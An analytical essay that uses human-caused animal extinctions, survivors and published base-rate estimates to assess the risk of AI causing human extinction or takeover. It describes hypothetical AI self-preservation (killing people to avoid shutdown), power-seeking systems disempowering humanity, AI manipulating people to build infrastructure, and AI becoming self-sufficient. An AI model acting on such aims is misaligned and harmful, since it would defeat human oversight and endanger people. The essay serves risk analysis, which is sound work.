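A later Hastings Center article, *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, adds that economic interest alone would not justify an extinction. By that standard, the thylacine bounty could not have been justified even if thylacines had killed as many sheep as farmers claimed.

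Kaebnick and colleagues also ask whether people accept the loss of the screwworm partly because parasites disgust them. Even conservationists have removed parasites, such as the condor louse, from the endangered animals those parasites need to survive. People who value species in general may still care very little about one they dislike.

### What people could have known

For most of history, people who killed the last animals of a species did not know that a species could go extinct. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus, who devised the modern system for naming species, refused in 1737 to believe that one could vanish. Pálsson explains that many people thought God had created every species once and for all.

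From 1796 onwards, the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared mammoth remains with living elephants and argued that the mammoth was a separate species that no longer existed, since an animal that large could hardly have escaped notice. kpurens writes in the online post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* that this ended the debate over extinction, but acceptance took longer. In a paper published in 1799, Thomas Jefferson still thought that the American interior had room for living mammoths.

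Cuvier also attributed extinctions to natural catastrophes, so his work did not show hunters that they could wipe out a species. *The end of the great auk* (2024), a review of Pálsson's book, says that mid-19th-century scientists generally thought species were either permanent or declining slowly and unavoidably. Before Newton went to Iceland in 1858, however, Darwin had predicted in his account of the *Beagle* voyage that the Falkland Islands wolf would go extinct like the dodo once settlers arrived. Pálsson therefore goes too far in crediting Newton with establishing that people could cause extinctions, and in saying that the idea was unheard of at the time of Newton's trip. Similarly, Congress would hardly have voted to restrict bison hunting if nobody had thought that people were destroying the bison, yet Heppler (2025), in *How Markets Replaced What Took Millennia to Build*, writes that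 19th-century Americans could not conceive of this.

Ice Age hunters knew none of this. They might have seen that mammoths were becoming rare nearby, but they could not have known how many lived elsewhere. Their part in the extinctions is therefore evidence of ignorance more than indifference. We can't tell whether they would have stopped if they had known, because they never had to make that choice.

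Losses that continued after people understood the danger are better evidence of indifference. The Tasmanian government could have protected the thylacine decades earlier, and the Australian government knew for years that the pipistrelle was disappearing. Drent thought he was taking most of the remaining caracaras. But continued killing does not prove that every hunter was indifferent, because when anyone can hunt a species, even people who want it to survive have less reason to hold back.

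### What the motives mean for the precedent

The Red List's threat categories distinguish hunting for use from persecution, but they do not record whether people expected or wanted a species to go extinct. Still, deliberate exterminations are clearly a small minority of human-caused extinctions. Accidental extinctions are common among snails, freshwater fish and island birds. Hunting for use was probably the main human cause of the megafauna's extinction, and it also wiped out the moa, the great auk and the passenger pigeon.

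This supports the claim that extinction does not require hostility, but "side effect" can be misleading. Tegmark used that phrase for how humanity might die, and compared it to the loss of the West African black rhinoceros. Their extinction may have been a side effect, but poachers shot the rhinos on purpose for their horns. If an AI took over farmland or water without regard for the people who needed it, their deaths would be closer to accidental, like those of fish in a drained lake.

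Farmers killed thylacines to protect their livestock, much as an AI might kill people to avoid being switched off. But the farmers stood to lose only some of their sheep, whereas an AI that was switched off might be unable to achieve any of its goals.

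## Which species survived, and what protected them?

Most species that met humans survived, including some that people hunted heavily. Writers who cite extinctions as a warning about AI usually mention only the species that died out, but comparing the two groups can show what protected the survivors.

Survival here means only that a species still exists. Bergman and colleagues estimate that the total number and mass of megafauna fell by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years. According to Svenning and colleagues, about 47 per cent of living mammal species that weigh 10 kg or more are at risk of extinction.

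A region can also look safe because its most vulnerable species have already died out. In *The ghosts of mammals past*, Turvey and Fritz (2011) studied 241 Holocene mammal extinctions and found support for this effect, known as an "extinction filter".

### Fast breeding and small size

Fast breeders had the best chance of surviving hunters. Johnson (2002), in *Determinants of loss of mammal species during the Late Quaternary ‘megafauna’ extinctions*, compared living and extinct species in nine groups of mammals. The body weight above which at least half the species died out ranged from 8 kg among lemurs to 386 kg among cattle, antelopes and their relatives. But in every group, species at that weight bred at nearly the same rate, about one offspring per female per year. Most species that bred more slowly died out, even if they were fairly small.

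Johnson estimated the breeding rates of extinct species from those of living relatives, so he had to leave out groups with no survivors, such as mammoths. His result still fits what we would expect from hunting, but it is less useful for predicting when a species would disappear. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul’s megafauna* tested this for Sahul, the landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea when sea levels were lower, and found that the species most vulnerable in population models did not disappear first.

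Small size and fast breeding gave much less protection against threats other than hunting. They did not save Maclear's rat on Christmas Island, for example.

### Larger brains

Mammals with large brains for their body size were also more likely to survive. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared brain cavity volume in 291 living species and 50 extinct ones. At the same body weight, the living species had brains 83 per cent larger on average. The gap was 53 per cent after the researchers adjusted for differences between major groups, such as carnivores and primates, and 14 per cent after they adjusted for how closely all the species were related. The last figure is the most reliable because related species tend to have similar brains, so they are not independent cases.

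The team suggests that larger brains helped animals cope with new predators and a changing climate. Geography may explain part of the result, since many of the smallest-brained animals lived in South America and Australia, where losses were severe. Body weight was still the best predictor of extinction, which seems to contradict Johnson. But the models did not include breeding rate, so the effect of weight may partly reflect slow breeding.

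Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, but this did not protect them from extinction. They died out around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. A reader commenting on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* points out that every other human-like species has also gone extinct. Researchers still dispute how much modern humans had to do with this, and Neanderthals left some of their genes in people alive today. But the most intelligent species may also have been the ones that competed most directly with modern humans.

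### Remote or unwanted places

Johnson found 29 slow-breeding species that survived in the regions he studied. Most lived in forests, mountains or other places where hunters would have had trouble seeing them. Among species under 100 kg, 68 per cent of the slow-breeding survivors lived in trees, compared with 23 per cent of the extinct species. Only the short-beaked echidna and the two species of bison had no such protection, and hunters later almost wiped out both bison species.

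Remoteness protects animals only until people arrive. Woolly mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off north-eastern Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, long after most mainland herds had died out. Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, survived around the uninhabited Commander Islands in the North Pacific until a shipwrecked Russian expedition found it in 1741. Fur hunters then killed the sea cows for food, and the species was extinct by 1768.

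Some places are easy to protect because few people want them. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) found that countries tend to put protected areas on high, steep land far from roads and cities. Much of the wildlife there might have survived without legal protection.

### Did evolving alongside humans protect African animals?

Sub-Saharan Africa may have lost fewer large animals than most other regions because its animals evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt to them. kpurens takes this as a hopeful sign that people could reduce the danger from AI by developing alongside it.

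Experience with human hunters is a plausible reason that some species survived, but the evidence is mixed. Animals in northern Eurasia had lived with earlier human hunters for a very long time before *Homo sapiens* arrived. Johnson found that slow breeders there fared at least as badly as those in Australia and the Americas, where there had been no earlier humans, so he doubts that inexperience mattered much. But he did not analyse Africa, and animals used to Neanderthals may still have been unprepared for *Homo sapiens*.

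Africa had also lost many kinds of giant animal much earlier. *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,327 fossil records to estimate how often African hoofed mammals, elephants and their relatives died out or split into new species over 23 million years. The diversity of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more was declining about four million years ago, long before any human ancestor could hunt them.

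As Africa dried, extinction rates roughly tripled among animals of all sizes. In the driest periods, species under 45 kg died out about 15 per cent faster than those over a tonne, but they also produced new species 2.2 times as fast. The largest animals therefore declined mainly because few new species replaced the ones that died out. Unlike in the Late Quaternary extinctions, large size did not make animals more likely to go extinct.

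In *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores*, Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2018) found a long decline in eastern Africa's giant herbivores and no evidence that early humans caused it. According to ASU News' *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018), they attributed the decline to falling carbon dioxide, which helped grass replace the trees and shrubs that many of these animals ate.

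Other research suggests that early humans contributed to some extinctions. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) found that more large carnivores died out as the brains of human ancestors and their relatives grew and as vegetation changed. *Trait-mediated speciation and human-driven extinctions in proboscideans* (Hauffe, Cantalapiedra and Silvestro, 2024) used a model similar to the 2026 study's and attributed some extinctions of elephants and their relatives to humans.

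The 2026 study explains why Africa had fewer kinds of giant animals by the time *Homo sapiens* appeared, but not why most of the remaining ones survived. It did not test whether they had adapted to humans. It also found no sign that large African species fared worse than small ones over the last 130,000 years, whereas Svenning and colleagues report that extinctions were strongly biased toward large animals even there.

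Long exposure to humans probably helped African animals survive, but other things may have helped too, such as tsetse flies, which carry diseases that kept herders and their cattle out of large areas. Even so, Bergman and colleagues found that the populations of Africa's surviving species also fell sharply. If the animals did adapt to humans, they probably did so over hundreds of thousands of years, as hunters killed the least wary. AI is changing within years, so Africa's example is a weak reason for optimism about it.

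### Usefulness to people

Cattle are among the most numerous large mammals on Earth, with a population of about 1.5 billion, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. The last known aurochs died in a Polish forest in 1627. The Indian aurochs also survives only in domestic form, according to Svenning and colleagues. Domestication may have hastened the loss of the wild animals, because herds of cattle needed the same pasture.

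Usefulness alone did not save animals. Mammoths and passenger pigeons were useful, but a hunter who spared one could not count on keeping its young, whereas a farmer who spares a cow can.

Few wild animals could have become livestock. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond (1997) counted 148 large land mammals that might have been candidates, and people domesticated 14 of them. He argued that the others failed because, for example, they grew too slowly, would not breed in captivity or were too dangerous.

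Animals that survive under human control also don't necessarily live well. Farmers decide which animals breed and when they die. Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed 51,000 chickens bred for meat, at an average age of 40 days. More than a quarter walked poorly, and about 3 per cent could hardly walk. kpurens gives the happier example of dogs, whose partnership with people benefits both. But people control dogs' breeding too, and some breeds have trouble breathing as a result. Humans kept alive by an AI because they were useful might have no more freedom than livestock.

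### Deliberate protection

Breeding rates, brain size and living in trees protected animals whether or not people cared about them. Domestication depended partly on the animals' traits and partly on what people wanted. Deliberate protection depends mainly on human values and institutions, although fast-breeding species recover sooner.

Europe has some of the clearest recoveries. Since the 1960s, its populations of beavers and European bison have each grown by more than 16,000 per cent and its wolf population by more than 1,800 per cent. Svenning and colleagues, who report these figures, credit greater public tolerance. The percentages are so large partly because very few animals were left. European bison had died out in the wild by 1927, and all those alive today descend from 12 captive animals.

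Conservation prevented an estimated 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions between 1993 and 2020, according to *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* by Friederike Bolam and colleagues (2021). Ten bird and five mammal species did die out, or probably did, over the same period, so without conservation there would have been about three to four times as many extinctions. The estimates depend on experts' judgements of how likely each threatened species would have been to die out without help, because nobody can observe what would have happened. Many of the species are still in danger.

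*The positive impact of conservation action* (Penny Langhammer and colleagues, 2024) instead combined 186 studies that directly compared places or populations where people had taken action with similar ones where they had not. In two-thirds of the 665 comparisons, conservation had improved the state of nature or at least slowed its decline. Some projects backfired. For example, seahorses became rarer in protected areas off Australia because their predators became more common. Projects that researchers monitor this carefully may be better run than most, so the success rate across all projects could be lower.

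### The whaling moratorium

Whales were hard to protect because they breed slowly and ships from many countries hunted them in waters that nobody owned. In 1946, whaling nations agreed to set up the International Whaling Commission to manage the hunt. For years it set a single quota for the Antarctic, and fleets raced to take as much of it as they could before the season closed.

*Evidence for increases in Antarctic blue whales based on Bayesian modelling* (Trevor Branch and colleagues, 2004) estimates that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from 239,000 before whaling to about 360 in 1973. The International Whaling Commission had banned the hunting of blue whales in the 1960s, but Soviet fleets secretly kept killing protected species. International observers did not sail with the fleets until 1972.

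In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The measure needed a three-quarters majority, and many of the countries in favour had no whaling industry to lose. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

Some whale populations have recovered strongly. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation*, estimated that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell from about 27,000 in 1830 to 450 in the 1950s, then recovered to 93 per cent of their original number. The moratorium explains only part of the recovery, because the commission had already banned humpback hunting in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963 and cheaper substitutes had reduced demand for whale oil.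 Still, the recovery is good evidence that rules can restrain competitors. It helped that there were few large whaling fleets and that observers could watch them, but the rules came after most of the whales were dead.

### Gorillas today

Gorillas, which Bostrom uses to illustrate dependence on a more powerful species, are doing well in one small area. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) reports that mountain gorillas increased from about 300 in 1990 to 1,063. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* explains that the 1,063 comes from older surveys, which counted 604 animals in the Virunga mountains in 2015–16 and 459 in Bwindi, in Uganda, and neighbouring Sarambwe, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in 2018. The 1990 figure is probably too low, since Scientific American gives 300 for Bwindi alone in 1997.

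A newer count of the gorillas in Bwindi and Sarambwe is under way, and IGCP (2025), a gorilla conservation programme, said the results would come out in 2026. On 1 October 2026, Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) quoted a Ugandan official who said that preliminary data showed growth but that the final results were not ready. The biologist Katerina Guschanski warns in The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* that even a finished count can be wrong. She and her colleagues used DNA to check a nest-based count from 2006 of about 340 gorillas in Bwindi, and found only about 300.

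The Ugandan official credits the growth partly to sharing tourist income with people who live near the gorillas, which gives them a reason to want the animals alive. The main threats he names are diseases that gorillas catch from people, fighting in eastern Congo, and climate change, which could affect the gorillas' food.

IUCN moved mountain gorillas from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2018, but they are only about 0.3 per cent of all gorillas, and IUCN still lists both gorilla species as Critically Endangered. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees in Western Equatorial Africa* (Samantha Strindberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated that there were about 360,000 western lowland gorillas in 2013 and that their number was falling by 2.7 per cent a year, a rate that would halve the population in about 25 years.

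## What base rate does the record give?

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases, and then adjust for what is unusual about the new case. They call the set of past cases the reference class. Similarly, an insurer prices a new driver's policy using the accident records of other drivers of the same age.

The species that met humans look like a natural reference class for people who might meet a more capable AI, because some died out and others survived. In 2023, two researchers published early attempts to use them this way. One calculated a probability of human extinction from the animal losses, and the other used the losses mainly to work out which features make a threat dangerous.

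### From lost megafauna to a probability

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that outperforms humans. He knew of no earlier attempt. His classes include past inventions, known threats such as asteroids, and consumer products with dangerous defects. He gave the most weight to the arrival of "relatively superintelligent" species, those much more intelligent than the species before them.

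He started with the share of megafauna species that died out after humans arrived, which he put at 50 per cent. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and as far as he knew the other seven had caused no extinctions, so he divided 50 per cent by eight to get an average of 6.25 per cent per great ape species. Dividing instead by about 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent.

He repeated the calculation with other measures of loss. For genera (groups of closely related species), he divided by the number of great ape genera, which is four, and by the number of primate genera, which is 72.

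| Measure of loss | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He also found that each introduced species of predatory mammal on islands raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eating mammals had no effect.

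The megafauna took tens of thousands of years to disappear, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much of that loss an AI could cause in 50 years. If AI changes the world at the pace of a biological species, it could cause almost none of the loss in that time, so in that case he set the human-based rates to zero. If the amount of computation matters instead, 50 years of AI could match all the thinking humans did before and during the extinctions, so in that case he counted the rates in full. His final figures give weight to both assumptions.

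The resulting 50-year estimates for this class run from 0 to 67 per cent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69 per cent and their weighted geometric mean is 0.524 per cent. The same document later gives 8.24 and 0.907 per cent for what seem to be the same quantities, so the decimal places are not reliable.

The two means differ so much because the geometric mean gives small numbers far more influence. To calculate the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converted each probability into odds, multiplied the odds together, took a root, and converted the result back into a probability. With equal weights, the three figures for megafauna species alone (50, 6.25 and 0.11 per cent) have an arithmetic mean of 18.8 per cent but a geometric mean of 4.0 per cent.

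When he pooled all his reference classes, he got a prior, or starting estimate, of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for AI-caused human extinction by 2070. The geometric average was about 0.03 per cent and the arithmetic average about 4 per cent. Among the animal figures, only the undivided figure for megafauna losses reached 50 per cent. Known threats such as asteroids and biological weapons averaged about 0.005 per cent over 50 years.

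Dividing by the number of ape or primate species is the weakest step. It treats the arrival of orangutans as equivalent to the arrival of humans, and dividing by all 450 primates does the same for mouse lemurs. Freitas-Groff defends the division on the grounds that primates have large frontal lobes and use tools. Leaving it out, however, treats the one species known to have caused widespread extinction as typical. But humans are probably also the most intelligent species, and he accepts that this could make the undivided figure a better guide to AI, or even too low.

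### Does AI take resources more often than it kills?

Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of humanity's current resources AI would control. His estimates range from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent. The expected share is therefore well above the chance of extinction, which surprised him. He concluded that people should worry about a future in which humans survive but AI controls much of the world.

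The animal record contributes little to that result. In the species class alone, the average share of resources captured over 50 years is 5.99 per cent, slightly below the 6.69 per cent for extinction. The large gap comes from other classes, such as forecasts of automation and the resources that governments and companies control. One measure is US government spending, at 44 per cent of national income. Freitas-Groff recognises that people give resources to governments more willingly than they might to an AI.

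The two numbers also measure different things. An expected share of 20 per cent could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of all resources or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them, and people would fare very differently in the two cases.

Still, losses since 1500 fit his conclusion. By 2005 humans were taking about a quarter of the potential plant growth on land, but only about 0.5 per cent of the species that IUCN has assessed are confirmed to have gone extinct since 1500. In the Ice Age, by contrast, a few million hunters used a tiny share of the world's resources but probably wiped out most of the largest animals. A species can therefore die out long before a rival controls much of the resources that species needs.

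### Extinctions beside human disasters

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt began *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023) with disasters that killed people. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within ten years, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Among the deadlier events, those that killed ten times as many people were about ten times as rare. He therefore put the rate of disasters that kill 10 per cent of people at 0.2 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years.

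The draft *Base Rates for Catastrophe* also covers other species. At the normal rate in the fossil record, about 4 per cent of species would die out in 40,000 years. The draft puts the loss over the period of the Late Quaternary extinctions at about 34 per cent of all mammal species. This is an overstatement, because the draft's table of body sizes shows that the 34 per cent covers only mammals of 10 kg or more.

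Steinhardt did not convert these losses into a probability for humans. He asked what makes a few predators dangerous when most do not wipe out their prey. The dangerous ones have other food to live on, as in the model by Bulte and colleagues, and they reach animals that have had no time to evolve defences against them. Humans were dangerous for both reasons, and they also had tools and could coordinate.

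He found several of the same features in AI. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, and people have had no chance to adapt to it. Developers could probably train AI systems to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can. AI might also cause political unrest by putting people out of work, or speed up the creation of engineered diseases. Against this, no earlier technology has caused a disaster as large as those he was counting, and AI could help prevent famines. He gave these two points less weight because almost no earlier technology could copy itself, adapt and coordinate.

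Steinhardt concluded that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent base rate. Both figures are for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years, not for human extinction. The 5 per cent comes entirely from human history, and the 10 is a personal judgement that he promised to justify in a later post. He drew a list of warning signs from the animal extinctions, but no number. This use of them is more modest than Freitas-Groff's, and safer, because researchers can check AI systems for those signs.

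### Changing the reference class

Suppose that someone wants a base rate for human extinction and has no particular answer in mind. The animal record offers at least these:

| Reference class | Share lost | Average loss per century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Described species since 1500, confirmed extinctions only | 951 of about 2 million (0.05%) | 0.01% |
| Described species since 1500, extrapolating from land snails | 150,000–260,000 of about 2 million (7.5–13%) | 1.4–2.5% |
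| Mammals of 50–150 kg, Late Quaternary | 41 of 113 (36%) | 0.09% |
| Mammals above 1,000 kg, Late Quaternary | 26 of 33 (79%) | 0.20% |
| Other human species | All (100%) | – |

The mammal counts come from Steinhardt's draft, and the extrapolation comes from Cowie and colleagues (2022). The shares range from 0.05 to 100 per cent, a factor of 2,000.

Smaller choices within a class also change the rate. The first figure is low partly because IUCN has assessed less than a tenth of described species, and counting only assessed species raises it to 0.5 per cent. An average adult human weighs about 60 kg, near the bottom of the 50–150 kg group. In the next group down (10–50 kg), only 23 of 215 species died out, or about 11 per cent.

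The last column spreads each loss evenly over its period, which is 40,000 years for the mammals. The snail-based estimate then becomes the fastest rate, and mammals of human size disappeared no faster than IUCN-assessed species have since 1500, at about 0.1 per cent a century. But an even spread is misleading too, because the losses in any one place could be sudden. New Zealand's moa were gone within about 200 years of the first settlement. A forecaster therefore has to choose a timescale as well as a set of species, and the fossil record doesn't show which timescale suits AI.

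The 100 per cent in the last row appears in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The post replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do. It imagines an optimist who points out that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0 per cent. A pessimist could answer that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times and wiped them out each time, so the rate is about 100 per cent. People call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". The post endorses neither figure, and its author puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent.

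Both rates have faults. The optimist's rate had to be zero, because nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone. The pessimist's rate assumes that each successor destroyed its predecessor, but a species can also disappear by slowly evolving into a new one, which Steinhardt notes may not count as a catastrophe. Researchers dispute whether modern humans destroyed even the Neanderthals.

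Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is useful even though people disagree about which reference class to use, because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. For example, anyone who gets a figure above 50 per cent from animals is probably relying on the largest mammals or on other human species.

### How many independent cases?

The table has a more basic problem than the choice of row. If a surgeon operates on 200 patients and half of them die, we learn a lot about that surgeon but very little about the next one the hospital hires.

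Hundreds of mammal extinctions show what tends to happen when *Homo sapiens* arrives, but an AI would be a new arrival, and the number of independent cases of a far more capable species arriving is close to one. Humans reached Australia, the Americas and New Zealand at different times, which provides several separate tests, but all of the same species. Steinhardt looked for evidence on whether more intelligent species often wipe out less intelligent ones. The closest he found was the study by Dembitzer and colleagues, which asked whether larger brains helped mammals survive.

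A formula that Freitas-Groff used for inventions shows how little one case can settle. If k catastrophes have occurred in n cases, the estimated rate is:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The added numbers represent a starting assumption that the rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. With nine threatening inventions and no human extinction, the formula gives 0.5/10, or 5 per cent. He did not apply it to species, but we can do so by counting an arrival as a catastrophe if it causes widespread extinction. If humans are the only case, the rate is 1.5/2, or 75 per cent. If they had caused no extinctions, it would still be 25 per cent.

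Counting all eight great ape species as cases lowers the estimate from 75 per cent to 17 per cent, and counting 450 primate species lowers it to 0.3 per cent. The three estimates use the same extinction record and differ only in which species count as a far more capable arrival.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence is enough to qualify. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. Humans' power may come as much from culture and technology as from individual intelligence, and Carlsmith notes that a human without them would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". He thinks it matters more that people can shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees could not shape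 how humans evolved.

The chimpanzee example can support either side. The other apes might belong in the count as clever species that did not take over, which would favour Freitas-Groff's lower figures. Or humans might have crossed a threshold of ability that chimpanzees have not. In that case only humans belong in the count, and the risk depends on whether AI would cross a similar threshold relative to humans. Comparing chimpanzees with mice can't show where such a threshold is.

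There are more cases if the species causing the harm need not be intelligent. Freitas-Groff mentions cyanobacteria, microbes that may have set off a global freeze, and early burrowing worms that may have wiped out some of the first complex organisms. The separate arrivals of invasive mammals on many islands add more. But a rat endangers ground-nesting birds because it eats their eggs, not because it is better than they are at most things. Cases like these are more independent of one another, but they look much less like the arrival of a superhuman AI.

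Some critics would give such estimates no role in government decisions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these probabilities are speculation made to look precise. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that data on deaths AI has already caused would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from current systems, and people are worried about future ones. Freitas-Groff also had trouble with such data, since no statistical distribution he tried fitted the few deaths in a database of AI incidents.

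A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, says that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is usually right about AI progress. This works for forecasts about next year's AI systems but can't work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to score one that came true.

The animal losses are enough to reject the claim that harm of this kind never happens, but we can't use them to estimate whether the probability for humans is nearer to 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent.

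### What a base rate leaves out

A base rate counts the species that died out, whatever the reason, so even a reliable one would not show whether the danger lies in competition or in a takeover. In the earlier example of a slow-breeding herd, either 20 competing bands of hunters or one impatient owner with complete control could wipe out the animals, and the total would rise by one in both cases.

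The same is true of a probability for humans. An overall risk of 6 per cent might consist of 5 per cent from AI systems that seize power and 1 per cent from a race that nobody controls, or the other way round. The base rate would be the same in both cases, but the best response would differ.

Accounting for the number of AI systems does not solve this. If 100 systems each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent, the same as for a single system with a 9.5 per cent chance. Freitas-Groff found that treating every AI company, patent or publication as a separate system raised his estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, though he calls the independence assumption unrealistic. More systems could bring more competition but also more chances for one of them to take over.

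To compare the routes, a forecaster has to build them into the estimate from the start. Carlsmith does this for one route, using an argument with six premises: people become able to build AI systems that plan and understand power; they have strong incentives to do so; safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; some of the unsafe systems seek power; those systems permanently disempower nearly everyone; and this is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

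He gave each premise a probability and reached an overall estimate of about 5 per cent by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022. His estimate includes futures in which people lose power but stay alive, so it is not directly comparable with Freitas-Groff's prior for extinction. His figure also leaves out catastrophes in which no AI system seeks power.

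## Do the conditions that led to animal extinctions hold for humans facing AI?

Extinct animals are a guide to the danger from AI only if humans are, or could come to be, in a similar position. In 2023, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that humans are not. They wrote that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it too heavily, or changing the climate or habitat until it can no longer live there. They argued that AI does none of these. People supply AI with its energy, chips and raw materials, so it isn't competing for them. It cannot physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them.

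Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died were probably more intelligent than plants. More recently, the brown tree snake wiped out birds on Guam. But if a species can wipe out more intelligent ones, an AI might not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI could kill millions of people, for instance if someone gave it control of nuclear weapons, but they don't expect this to cause extinction.

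Their list of three ways leaves out a common one. Many island species died out because people brought in predators or diseases. For example, a parasite that came with black rats probably killed off the native rats of Christmas Island. AI might do something similar by creating a new disease or helping someone create one. Richards and colleagues mention biological weapons only as weapons that governments might build and put under an AI's control.

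One objection to all three points is that they describe only the present. People control the mines and power stations today, but a company or country might gain an advantage over its rivals by handing more of that control to AI. Richards and colleagues partly agree. They write that if AI ran everything from mining to chip-making, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous and kill them. But they think this is unlikely for the foreseeable future, and that people could step in at many "checkpoints" along the long path towards it.

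A checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and act in time, as Australian officials failed to do for the Christmas Island pipistrelle. People have a much stronger motive to save themselves than to save a bat, but each step towards automation is also likely to be profitable. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might manipulate people into building power stations or using weapons for it, and suggest that training and software could protect people from this, as they do from fraudulent emails. Such measures are a weak defence against a system assumed to be better than humans at almost every mental task.

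### How long will AI need people?

Today's AI systems cannot keep running without people, who mine the metals, make the chips, run the power grid and replace parts that fail. An AI that destroyed humanity now would soon lose its electricity. Richards and colleagues compare AI's dependence on people to people's dependence on oxygen-producing plants, and expect a superintelligence to protect humans because it would need them.

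This protection would end once AI became what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "self-sufficient". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems with its own factories, mines and robots, which could keep growing without human labour. If a plague killed all humans, the AI systems could still maintain and repair themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) says that AI could plausibly become self-sufficient within five to ten years.

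Ajeya Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at anything they can do remotely on a computer by the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*. Such systems could first employ people to build robots. Within another year or two, the robots might gather raw materials, run chip factories and do repairs themselves. Journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in Asterisk, thinks AI self-sufficiency could take 50 years or longer because robotics and self-driving cars have progressed more slowly than people expected, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

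Robots are still far from able to do all the physical work that people do. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. Factories installed 603,000 robots that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend*. Most industrial robots repeat a narrow set of movements in a place people have prepared for them, and could not go out and mend a power line.

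Humanoid robots might eventually do a wider range of work, but there are few of them. Antena 3 reports in *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* that companies bought only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many of the buyers wanted them to produce training data for AI rather than to do useful work, and carmakers that are testing them usually have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, so sales would almost double every year. Rzeczpospolita reports that the Chinese company UBtech has opened a factory in which humanoid robots assemble other humanoids. This is a small step towards self-sufficiency, since assembling a robot is much easier than mining the ore and making the chips and motors.

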